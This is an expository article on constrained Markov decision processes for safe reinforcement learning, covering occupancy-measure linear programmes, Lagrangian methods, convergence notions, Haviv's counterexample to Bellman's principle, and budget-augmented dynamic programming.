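# Convergence and optimality in constrained Markov decision processes with safety constraints

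## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty, collects a reward, and must keep one or more expected costs within fixed limits. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, by adding these limits. Operations researchers used CMDPs well before they became common in safe machine learning. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) lists applications including admission control in telecommunication networks, hospital admission scheduling and infrastructure maintenance. In work on safety, the reward usually measures how well a system does its task and the costs measure harm, such as a robot's collisions.

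### The model and the constraint

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and a distribution ρ gives the probability of starting in each state. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

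A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it may use the whole history of the run and may randomise. A stationary policy uses only the current state, though it can still randomise: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward value of a policy is its expected discounted total,

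V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation covers the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own randomness. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget b. The cost value V_c(π) has the same formula with c in place of r, and the problem is to

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

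If there are several costs, each has its own inequality. A policy that satisfies all of them is feasible, and an optimal policy π* has the highest reward value of any feasible policy. Some papers reverse the inequality. For example, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) require a utility to stay above a threshold. Negating both sides turns this into a cost that must stay below a budget.

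A small example shows most of what is unusual about these problems. Suppose a delivery robot makes one decision. It can go "fast", with reward 1 and cost 1, or "slow", with reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.4. A policy is a number p, the probability of choosing "fast", so V_r and V_c both equal p. The best feasible choice is p = 0.4, with reward value 0.4. Neither deterministic policy is optimal, because "always fast" has cost 1, which exceeds the budget, and "always slow" is feasible but has reward value 0.

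### What a safety constraint can require

The constraint above limits the average cost over runs, and in the robot example 40% of runs have a cost of 1, well over the budget. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. Limiting the average is probably right for battery wear but probably not for injury to a pedestrian. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) catalogue seven formulations in use in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and the differences between them considerably affect how useful a guarantee is.

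The expected discounted cost is one of the most popular formulations, according to Wachi and colleagues, partly because it has the same structure as the reward value and so combines easily with it. But discounting makes later accidents count for less. With γ = 0.9, an accident at step 50 counts about 0.005 times as much as one at the start.

A constraint on the long-run average cost, which is the limit of (1/T) E[c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] as T grows, has the opposite bias. Distant steps all count equally, but costs in any finite initial period don't affect the average, so a system could run up a large cost while settling down and still satisfy the constraint exactly. This form is better suited to machinery or networks that run indefinitely than to systems whose early mistakes are irreversible.

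Another approach is to mark some states as unsafe and limit the probability of ever entering them during a run to at most δ. Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint. It is difficult to handle directly because the event "entered at some point" does not split into a sum over time steps. The usual solution is to limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states instead. By the union bound, the probability of at least one visit is at most the sum of the probabilities of a visit at each step, which equals the expected number of visits. A policy that keeps expected visits below δ therefore also keeps the probability below δ. However, the limit on visits is stricter, which can reduce the reward. For example, if a robot enters a ditch with probability 0.02 and then stays there for ten steps, its expected number of visits is 0.2. A limit of 0.1 on expected visits would rule out this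 policy, although a limit of 0.1 on the probability would allow it.

Hard constraints require the agent to stay out of the failure states with probability one. A related requirement keeps the total cost of every run, rather than the average, within the budget. Under either version, the robot can only choose "slow", since a run that goes fast costs 1 and no run costs 0.4. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints usually bring greater safety and a lower reward. Engineers often enforce them with a safety filter, a component that replaces any proposed action that would lead out of the safe set.

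### The problem as a linear programme

Although V_r and V_c depend on a policy in a complicated way, a change of variables makes the whole problem linear. The new variable is the occupancy measure,

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Reward and cost values are then weighted sums: (1 − γ) V_r(π) = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a), and likewise for the cost.

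Not every set of shares is possible, since an agent can only spend time in states that it reaches. Write ν(s) for the total share of state s, summed over actions. The condition is a balance of flows: time in s comes either from runs that start there or from transitions into it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that derives the basic theory step by step, shows that this condition and non-negativity together describe exactly the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. The CMDP therefore becomes the following linear programme:

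maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a) over all ν ≥ 0, subject to

ν(s) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′) for every state s, and

Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) b.

The solution ν gives the policy π(a | s) = ν(s, a)/ν(s) wherever ν(s) is positive, and the policy can be chosen arbitrarily elsewhere. The same formula shows why policies that use history do no better than stationary ones. Given any policy, we can compute its occupancy measure and apply the formula to get a stationary policy. The occupancy measures of both policies satisfy the same flow equations, which have only one solution because γ is below 1. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, and so the same reward and cost values.

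The programme for long-run averages is similar, except that the starting distribution and the discount factor drop out of the flow equation and the shares must sum to one. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives this version for unichain processes, in which, roughly, every stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

A linear programme can solve the problem exactly, but Chen and colleagues explain that it needs explicit transition probabilities and grows with the number of states and actions. A learning algorithm is therefore needed for cases such as a robot with a camera, which has far too many states to list and no known transition probabilities.

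### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The linear programme also explains the 0.4 in the robot example. Without a budget, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. A linear objective attains its maximum at some corner, so an ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal deterministic policy. A budget cuts the polytope with a plane, creating new corners partway along the old edges. An optimum at one of these new corners is a blend of two deterministic policies. For the robot, the polytope is the segment from p = 0 to p = 1, and the budget cuts it at 0.4.

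A problem with few constraints needs only a little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would. With one constraint, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. The same paper shows that if the policy may depend on time, the agent needs to randomise only up to some step and can act deterministically from then on. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a sharper count based on the constraints that bind at the optimum. If these span a space of dimension k, it is enough to choose at random once, at the start, among k + 1 deterministic policies.

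*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random decisions are hard to explain or account for, which is a serious objection in applications like autonomous driving. But requiring a deterministic policy can lose most of the achievable reward, and it makes the problem computationally hard. Even deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

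The proof takes a directed graph with N vertices and treats vertices as states and outgoing edges as actions. Each departure from one chosen vertex earns a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that tours every vertex once and returns earns 1 + γ^N + γ^{2N} + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ^N), and no other deterministic policy earns exactly that amount. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force the value to equal this number. Checking feasibility among deterministic policies would therefore also decide whether the graph has such a tour, which is an NP-complete problem. Among randomised policies, checking feasibility only requires determining whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

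A constraint can also make the best policy depend on where runs start. The blog post illustrates this with two states, and Ding and colleagues reuse the example. In cost form, an agent in the left state can stay, with no reward and no cost, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state it remains for good, with reward 1 and cost −1 at each step; the negative cost works as a credit. The budget is zero. Take γ = 0, so that only the first step counts, and let β be the probability of starting on the left. If the agent stays left with probability p, the constraint is

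β(1 − p) − (1 − β) ≤ 0.

For β above one half, the reward is highest at p = (2β − 1)/β. The agent should move right two times in three when β = 0.6, one time in three when β = 0.75, and never when β = 1. The left state is the same in all three cases, but the runs that start on the right contribute different amounts of credit to the common budget. The effect also occurs when the future counts, since Ding and colleagues find a unique optimum at p = 1/2 for γ = 1/4 and β = 7/9.

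In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, a single policy is best from every starting state. This difference is why the usual form of Bellman's principle fails under a constraint, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) observes for problems of fixed length. With long-run averages, the optimal value does not depend on the starting state if the agent can get from any state to any other, because the finite journey between them does not affect the average.

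### Multipliers, slack and error

Most learning algorithms avoid the linear programme and work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much each unit of cost reduces L. For any fixed λ, the term λb is constant, so maximising L is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc. Minimising L over λ for each policy recovers the constraint. If the policy is infeasible, L falls to minus infinity as λ grows. If the policy is feasible, the minimum is V_r(π), reached at λ = 0, or at every λ if the cost exactly meets the budget. Maximising this minimum over policies is therefore equivalent to the original problem. Under standard conditions, maximising over policies for each λ and then minimising over λ gives the same value, a property known as a zero duality gap.

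Proofs about algorithms that search for the right price usually need to know how far they must search, and here they rely on the Slater condition. It requires some policy that meets the constraint with room to spare, V_c(π̄) ≤ b − ξ for some ξ > 0, and ξ is the Slater margin. Ding and colleagues use it to bound every optimal multiplier λ*:

λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

For the robot, "slow" serves as π̄. Its margin and the reward difference are both 0.4, so the bound is 1, which happens to equal the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In practice nobody knows V_r(π*) beforehand, so the same authors use the cruder range from 0 to 1/((1 − γ)ξ). A small margin widens this range and makes the search longer. With γ = 0, the upper end is 2.5 for the robot, but it would be 100 if the budget were 0.01.

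If the budget is zero and costs cannot be negative, the Slater condition fails because no policy can have an expected cost below the budget. In the robot example, every Lagrange multiplier of at least 1 is then optimal. This case matters because an expected cost of zero means that the cost is zero with probability 1. The budget is therefore a hard constraint, and theorems that assume the Slater condition do not cover it.

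Two numbers describe how far a policy is from solving the problem. The optimality gap, V_r(π*) − V_r(π), is how much less reward the policy gets than the optimal policy π*. The constraint violation, max(0, V_c(π) − b), is the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit b. When there are several costs, Chen and colleagues combine the violations by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A policy is ε-optimal if both the gap and the violation are at most ε. Neither number is informative alone. For example, a robot that goes fast with probability 0.45 has an optimality gap of −0.05, which looks better than optimal, but only because its cost exceeds the limit by 0.05.

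### What "converges" can mean

A learning algorithm for a CMDP produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_T, and usually a sequence of multipliers. Convergence theorems differ in which object they describe, and a reader who misses the difference can easily think an algorithm has a guarantee that nobody has proved.

Convergence of the value means that the algorithm's estimate of the best achievable reward approaches V_r(π*), which is 0.4 for the robot. This estimate helps in deciding whether the best reward possible within a budget is high enough, but it does not supply a policy that achieves that reward within the budget.

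Many theorems instead concern averages over training, where the mean of the reward values V_r(π_t) approaches the optimum and the mean of the cost values approaches the budget or something below it. Suppose an algorithm outputs "always slow" in 60 of 100 rounds and "always fast" in the other 40. The average reward and average cost are both 0.4, so the gap and the violation are both zero. But none of the 100 policies is satisfactory, because 60 earn no reward and 40 exceed the budget by 0.6.

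Such an average can be run as a mixture policy, which draws one of the T policies at random and follows it for the whole run, so its reward and cost values equal the training averages. Chen and colleagues warn that averaging the action probabilities in each state is a different operation. For example, there might be two doors in a row with a prize behind the second, and one policy that opens both doors and another that opens neither. An even mixture reaches the prize half the time. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a policy that opens each door with probability one half, which reaches the prize only a quarter of the time. To get a single stationary policy equivalent to the mixture, one has to average the occupancy measures and then divide as before. The resulting policy opens the first door half the time and the second door always, because only an agent that opens doors reaches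 the second one.

Mixtures are still awkward to deploy. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) objects that they require storing every policy from training, and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) objects that the constraint holds only in expectation over the random draw. The second objection matters more the longer a drawn policy stays in use. If an operator draws once and uses that policy for a thousand deliveries, there is a 40% chance that all thousand go fast.

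Last-iterate convergence concerns the final policy, π_T. Ding and colleagues require its optimality gap and constraint violation each to be at most ε, with no averaging over earlier policies. For the robot, p itself must approach 0.4. The final policy still randomises, but afresh at each decision, so a thousand deliveries would include about 400 fast ones. Ding and colleagues add that a purely asymptotic theorem, which guarantees eventual convergence but gives no rate, is of limited use even for the last iterate, because the policy may oscillate and overshoot for an arbitrarily long time before it converges.

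Some stronger results guarantee that the final policy does not violate the constraint at all. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs via Decaying* (2026) proves such a result with an optimality gap of order ε, and argues that convergence on average may obscure safety risks in the final policy. An algorithm can achieve zero violation by aiming below the budget. If the robot's designer sets the target at 0.39 and the algorithm lands within 0.01 of it, p lies between 0.38 and 0.40, so the expected cost stays within the true budget and the lost reward is at most 0.02.

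## Does Bellman's principle of optimality hold under a constraint?

Bellman's principle holds under a constraint only in a modified form: a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal at later states, but generally for a different budget at each of them. An ordinary Markov decision process needs no such adjustment. If V*(s) is the highest reward value that any policy achieves from state s, then

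V*(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) },

and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from all states at once. This is the Bellman equation. Dynamic programming relies on it because it lets an algorithm choose the best action in s without knowing how the agent got there.

Without a constraint, the principle holds by a replacement argument. Suppose a policy is optimal from state x and sometimes reaches state y, but another policy does better from y. The agent could then follow the first policy until it reaches y and switch to the second. This would raise the reward value from x, so the first policy was not optimal. Under a constraint, the last step can fail because the switch may push the average over all runs from x above the budget, even if the second policy stays within the budget when runs start at y.

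### Haviv's counterexample

The standard example of this failure comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses it in detail. The example uses long-run averages, so here V_r(π, s) and V_c(π, s) are the expected average reward and cost per step for runs that start in s. The cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so V_c is the expected share of time spent in unsafe states. The budget is 0.125.

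The agent always starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it enters chain 1, where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in unsafe states. Otherwise it moves to y, the only state where it has a choice of action. Action a leads to chain 2, where it earns 10 per step and spends 0.05 of its time in unsafe states. Action b leads to chain 3, where it earns 20 per step and spends 0.10 of its time in unsafe states. Each chain is a group of states that the agent can't leave once it enters.

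| Action at y | Reward from x | Cost from x | Reward from y | Cost from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0.125 | 10 | 0.05 |
| b | 10 | 0.15 | 20 | 0.10 |

For runs that start in x, choosing a has an expected cost of 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.125, which exactly meets the budget, while choosing b has an expected cost of 0.15, which exceeds it. Choosing b with probability q gives 0.125 + 0.025q, which exceeds the budget for any q > 0, so the only feasible policy from x is to always choose a. For runs that start in y, both actions are feasible and b gives twice the reward. The unique optimal policy from x is therefore not optimal from y in the same problem, even though half of all runs from x pass through y.

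### A Bellman equation with a price

Chong and colleagues recover part of the principle by charging for cost. Take a policy π* and a starting state x, and suppose there are a multiplier λ, a constant v and a bounded function h on the states such that:

1. π* is feasible from x, so V_c(π*, x) ≤ b;
2. λ ≥ 0;
3. λ(V_c(π*, x) − b) = 0, which means that the price can be positive only if π* uses up the whole budget (complementary slackness);
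4. v + h(s) = max_a { r(s, a) − λ(c(s, a) − b) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) } for every state s, and π* always takes a maximising action.

Then π* is optimal from x and its average reward is v. The fourth condition is the Bellman equation of an ordinary long-run-average problem with reward r − λ(c − b), where h(s) measures the lasting advantage of starting in s. The other three are the usual optimality conditions for a problem with an inequality constraint. Chong and colleagues do not claim this result is new, and it resembles theorems in Altman's textbook on CMDPs.

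The proof is short. Let π be any feasible policy. At each state it visits, its action does no better than the maximum, so v + h(s) is at least its priced reward plus the expected h of the next state. Add these inequalities over T steps of a run, take expectations and divide by T. The h terms cancel except for the first and last, and these vanish as T grows because h is bounded. This leaves

v ≥ V_r(π, x) − λ(V_c(π, x) − b).

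Since π is feasible and λ is nonnegative, the subtracted term is at most zero, so v ≥ V_r(π, x). For π*, every inequality is an equality and the subtracted term is zero by complementary slackness, so v = V_r(π*, x), and no feasible policy has a higher reward than π*.

The assumptions in the published statement are slightly too weak, because it requires the fourth condition only at states that π* visits. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for no reward or walk into a room that gives a reward of 100 per step. Setting v and h to zero at the agent's current position and h to −1,000 in the room makes staying look like the best action, and no required condition rules this out because the agent never visits the room. The proof compares π* with all feasible policies, so the inequality must hold at least at every state those policies can reach.

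The theorem also does not cover Haviv's problem, the example that prompted it, although Chong and colleagues apply its consequences there. The theorem uses a single constant v, and once the agent is in a chain that it can't leave, its average priced reward must equal v. That average is −0.075λ in chain 1 and 10 + 0.075λ in chain 2. The two are equal only if λ is about −67, which the second condition forbids.

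This can be repaired by letting v differ between states, as is usual for ordinary problems with several separate chains. With a Lagrange multiplier of 200, v is −15 in chain 1 and 25 in y, so it is 5 in x, which is the reward of choosing a. The two actions tie at this value, so the multiplier alone would not determine the policy. Any larger multiplier also supports a. No policy from x has a cost below 0.125, so the Slater condition fails and there is no largest suitable multiplier.

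If runs start in y, by contrast, the optimal action b leaves part of the budget unused, so complementary slackness sets the Lagrange multiplier to zero. An agent that kept a multiplier of 200 or more could still choose a at y, and that choice would satisfy the Bellman equation for the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. But the agent would be solving the problem for runs that start in x, since the budget and its multiplier do not carry over to later states as the equation does.

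### The residual budget

It is possible to calculate the budget for which π* does remain optimal at y. Let p be the probability that a run from x is in y at step t, and let m be the average cost that π* goes on to incur in the runs that are elsewhere at that step. Early steps do not count in a long-run average, so the total cost from x is p V_c(π*, y) + (1 − p)m. Keeping this within b requires

V_c(π*, y) ≤ (b − (1 − p)m) / p.

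The right-hand side is the residual budget at y. In Haviv's example it is (0.125 − 0.5 · 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, and only a satisfies that limit. The residual budget is below the original limit of 0.125 because runs that enter chain 1 use 0.2. Chong and colleagues describe the difference of 0.075 as the part of the constraint that the agent has "spent" between x and y.

The replacement argument works again. If another policy met the residual budget at y and earned more reward from there, the agent could switch to it on reaching y at step t. The average over all runs from x would still be within b, and the reward from x would rise, which contradicts the optimality of π*. This argument needs no multiplier, so it also covers Haviv's problem. It assumes that the agent can use the time step to choose its actions, since it might also visit y at other times.

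This result is less useful than the original principle. The residual budget depends on m, and m depends on what π* does in all the other branches, so the agent needs to know the optimal policy before it can compute the limit at y. The result is useful for checking a policy but does not directly give a way to compute one backwards from the last step.

### Should a limit depend on what can no longer happen?

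Once the agent is in y, it cannot enter chain 1, yet chain 1 is the only reason it is not allowed to choose b. Chong and colleagues accept this concern as legitimate and relate it to time consistency, a requirement on plans that economists have long studied. They cite Alexander Shapiro's 2009 version, under which optimal decisions should not depend on scenarios that the agent knows cannot occur.

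Their example "squander or save" shows that a residual budget can also be much too loose. A person enters a lottery and wins with a small probability ε. A loser chooses whether to buy a yacht, and a winner chooses whether to squander the money or save it. The constraint is that the expected share of time spent broke may not exceed 0.3. For losers this share is 0.4 with a yacht and 0.2 without one, so if choices have to be deterministic they can't buy it. The residual budget for winners is then

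(0.3 − (1 − ε) · 0.2) / ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

With ε = 0.01 this is 10.2, which is more than 1, the largest possible share of time. The constraint therefore allows a winner to do anything, and Chong and colleagues conclude that squandering is optimal whenever ε is below 1/11. Winning is so rare that a winner who goes broke barely affects the average. This is a serious defect in a safety constraint. A robot could behave recklessly after an unusual sensor fault and still satisfy its budget, because such faults seldom occur.

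Haviv favours a sample-path constraint, which requires each run's long-run share of unsafe time to stay within the budget with probability one. A policy is then feasible from x exactly when it is feasible from every state it can reach from x, so the budget stays the same throughout, which rules out squandering. But in Haviv's own example no policy is feasible, because half of the runs enter chain 1 and spend 0.2 of their time in unsafe states whatever the agent does.

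Chong and colleagues respond that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions. The agent has no control over whether it enters chain 1, so they would apply the limit of 0.125 separately in chains 2 and 3 and drop it in chain 1. Action b is then optimal from both x and y.

This solution restores consistency, but the expected unsafe share from x is now 0.15, which no longer meets the original requirement. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. If a regulator allows a fleet of machines a total accident rate, unavoidable accidents in one place reduce the number allowed elsewhere, and a is the right choice. If 0.125 is the most risk that anyone should face in a given situation, b is fine and chain 1 needs to be addressed separately. The proposal is also less convincing if the agent can influence its chance of entering chain 1, since some limit must then apply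 to that decision.

### What time consistency depends on

In *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) define time consistency for problems of fixed length. A planner who solves the problem again at every step is time consistent if the rules from the first solution remain optimal in all the later problems.

Whether Bellman's principle holds under a constraint depends on what information the decision rules use. A fixed timetable of actions, computed at the start, generally stops being optimal once an unexpected disturbance changes the state. Rules that react to the current state remain optimal, but they may no longer be optimal if the planner adds a constraint on an expectation or probability at the final step. Such a constraint depends on the distribution of final states across all possible runs, which cannot be determined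 from the current state of one run alone.

One solution is to treat the probability distribution over states as the state, but this distribution is usually too large to compute with. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) point out in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* that the resulting rules also still depend on the budget set at the start. They use a stricter definition, under which the remaining rules must be optimal for every value of the current parameters. An expected constraint generally breaks this condition when the state is the only parameter, but the condition can hold again if the planner also tracks the remaining constraint level. In Haviv's example, the planner needs to know both that the agent is in y and that it has a remaining budget of 0.05 to justify choosing a.

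Whether a policy is time consistent also depends on how one measures optimality at later stages. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, make this point for risk measures, which score a random cost by more than its average. Given a policy that no other policy uniformly beats, they construct later measures that make it time consistent by considering only outcomes where it costs no more than its rival. Almost any reasonable policy can pass such a test, so time consistency means little unless the later measures are chosen independently of the policy. The residual budget is open to a milder form of this criticism because it is calculated from π*.

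### Why the starting point matters

Haviv's example depends on several chains that cannot reach one another. If each chain instead had a tiny probability per step, the same for all three, of sending the agent back to x, every run would pass through x repeatedly, and about half of its long stays would be in chain 1. An agent that always chose b would then have a long-run unsafe share of about 0.15 whether it started in x or in y. The policy would exceed the budget from both states, so the conflict between them would disappear.

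More generally, if a policy has the same long-run cost from every state, then m equals V_c(π*, x). When that cost equals the budget b, the formula gives a residual budget of b at every state. When the cost is lower, the residual budget is larger than b, but π* is still feasible for b and therefore optimal. This is why theorems about long-run averages often assume that the process has a single recurring chain.

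Discounting causes the same problem even without separate chains, since the early steps keep a fixed weight in the total. If a run is certain to reach y at step t without having incurred any cost, an expected cost of C from then on counts only γ^t C at the start, so the residual budget is b/γ^t. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, this budget is about 2.9 after 10 steps. After 22 steps it is above 10, the largest possible total when costs never exceed 1 per step, so the original constraint no longer restricts the agent. If the agent solved the problem again at step 22 with a fresh budget of 1, it could well choose a different policy.

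Relatedly, the starting distribution matters because all starting states share one budget. Tercan and Ozay (2025) prove in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the optimal value of a discounted CMDP is a concave function of the starting distribution. In an ordinary Markov decision process it is linear, so the value for a mixture of starting states is the average of their separate values.

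The two-state example from the previous section shows the difference. With γ = 0 and a budget of zero, the optimal value is the smaller of 1 and 2(1 − β), where β is the probability of starting on the left. The value is 0 when the process always starts on the left and 1 when it always starts on the right. An even mixture also gives 1, rather than their average of 0.5, because credit from the right is transferred to the left. Haviv's x acts much like an even mixture of starting in chain 1 and starting in y, except that the credit goes from y to chain 1.

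An agent can avoid this dependence by choosing its policy based on the starting state and staying within the budget from each starting state separately. Tercan and Ozay note that this requires solving a separate problem for every starting state, which is impractical when there are many. It can also reduce the reward. In the two-state example with an even mixture, the value falls from 1 to 0.5.

They therefore derive bounds on how much the optimal value can change when the starting distribution does. The tightest bound in their numerical comparison reuses the multiplier λ from the original solution. If W(s) is the highest value achievable from s with reward r − λc, then the optimal value for any new starting distribution is at most λb plus the average of W over that distribution. Solving the two-state example at β = 0.75 gives λ = 1 and a bound of 2(1 − β) for other values of β. The bound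 is exact when β is at least one half, but at β = 0.2 it gives 1.6 and the true value is 1. It limits only the reward that a better policy could add, so an operator still has to check whether the old policy stays within budget under the new starting distribution. The policy that is optimal at β = 0.6 would exceed the budget by 0.25 at β = 0.75.

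## Can dynamic programming be made to work again?

Dynamic programming works for CMDPs if the state includes enough information about the constraint, or if the constraint is replaced with one that applies separately in each state. Only some of these changes solve the original problem. Others require every run, or every state, to stay within the limit, which is usually stricter than the original constraint and can reduce the reward.

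### Carrying the budget in the state

The residual budget in the previous section had a circular definition, since computing it required the optimal policy. The circle disappears if the algorithm finds the best reward for every possible budget and lets the agent divide its budget among the states it might enter next. Let V(s, b) be the highest reward value from s with an expected cost of at most b. Then

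V(s, b) = max { r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′(s′)) },

where the maximum is over actions a and promised budgets b′(s′), one for each successor state, such that

c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′) ≤ b.

Each promise must be at least the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from s′, or the agent could not keep it. If the agent may randomise, it can choose the action and promises at random, and the inequality then has to hold only on average.

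In Haviv's example, an agent at x with a budget of 0.125 has to promise chain 1 at least 0.2, which leaves y a residual budget of 0.05. The agent can mix actions a and b at y, so the best reward there is the smaller of 200b and 20 for any budget b of at least 0.05. With 0.05, it earns 10 by always choosing a, so V(x, 0.125) = 5. For b between 0.125 and 0.15, V(x, b) = 200b − 20, and the slope of 200 is the smallest multiplier that supports a.

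If the agent instead starts in y with a budget of 0.125, the relevant entry is V(y, 0.125) = 20, and the agent chooses b. The two choices no longer conflict because the agent makes them in different augmented states. A policy that is optimal from (x, 0.125) is also optimal from (y, 0.05).

This repair solves the original problem exactly, so it keeps that problem's weaknesses. Promising a budget of 1 to a successor state reached with probability 0.01 uses only 0.01 of the current budget, so the policy can still use up a large budget in an unlikely state.

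Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, prove a version of the equation for fixed-length problems and deterministic policies that may use history. Chen and Blankenship (2004) gave an earlier version. According to Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, their value functions depend on the state and on a whole function of thresholds, and they gave no specific algorithm for computing those value functions.

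Chow and Pavone also allow constraints that penalise variation in cost. They replace the expected promise with a one-step risk measure, such as the mean plus a multiple of the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean. The recursion still works because they build the total risk from one-step risks, so the risk from a state onwards doesn't depend on how the agent got there. At Haviv's x, for example, promises of 0.2 and 0.05 have a mean of 0.125 and an average excess of 0.0375. With a multiple of 1, the total is 0.1625, so even a would exceed the limit.

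The main drawback of this repair is the larger state space. *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints* (2015) uses the same recursion on a uniform grid. With 100 possible budgets and ten successor states, a naive search would compare 100¹⁰ ways of assigning budgets to the successors for each action. If policies can be randomised, V is concave in b, and the search is much easier because the agent can give each further unit of budget to the successor where it adds the most reward. V can jump if policies must be deterministic. For the delivery robot, it is 0 for every budget below 1 and 1 from there on.

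### Does value iteration still converge?

Value iteration starts with a guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In an ordinary discounted problem, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An update with this property is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point.

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) proves that its update for discounted CMDPs is never a contraction when there are at least two actions. The update estimates the reward and cost of each action together, then selects the mixture of actions with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. A tiny error in estimated cost can greatly change this mixture. Suppose the budget is 0.4, and two actions have rewards 0 and 1 and estimated costs 0.399 and 0.401. The best mixture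 is half and half, with reward 0.5. If the second cost estimate falls to 0.4, the agent always chooses the second action and the reward doubles to 1.

Carrara and colleagues therefore cannot guarantee convergence or a unique fixed point, although their algorithm converged in simulated dialogue and driving tasks. They conjecture that the update is a contraction if estimated reward changes by less than 1/γ − 1 per unit of estimated cost. With γ = 0.9 this limit is about 0.11, so the condition would exclude even the delivery robot, whose reward rises by one unit per unit of cost.

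The difficulty comes from estimating costs during the iteration, and the equation with promised budgets avoids this. Solving an ordinary Markov decision problem beforehand gives the lowest achievable cost from each state, so the permitted actions and promises don't depend on the current guess for V. If two guesses differ by at most d, their updates differ by at most γd, so the iteration converges. The agent also stays within its budget b. After T steps, its expected discounted cost so far plus γ^T times the expected outstanding promise is at most b, and the second term vanishes as T grows because the promises are bounded.

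The promised budgets do need to differ between successors. Carrara and colleagues attach a single next budget to each action and give it to every possible successor. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, where it can incur a cost of 1 to earn a reward of 10 in the first room or 1 in the second. With an expected budget of 0.5, and ignoring discounting, it should incur the cost only in the first room, for an expected reward of 5. If both rooms receive the same budget, the best it can do is 2.75. This contradicts their theorem, stated for random transitions, that the optimal values are a fixed point of their update. Giving each successor its own budget removes the problem.

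A single policy trained with this method covers a range of budgets, so an operator can change the budget while the system is running. The method also chooses the mixture efficiently. It plots each option's estimated cost and reward as a point, finds the upper edge of the convex hull, and mixes the two adjacent corners whose costs lie on either side of the budget. For the robot, these corners are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a budget of 0.4 gives "fast" a probability of 0.4.

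### Tracking the cost already spent

Another approach is to make the cost the agent has incurred so far part of the state. This is simpler than dividing a budget among possible futures because the agent can observe this cost. *Sauté RL* (Sootla and colleagues, 2022) does this to keep every run within its budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) describes the method as tracking the remaining budget in an extra state variable and setting the reward to minus infinity once that variable is negative. The augmented problem has no separate constraint, so the ordinary Bellman principle applies.

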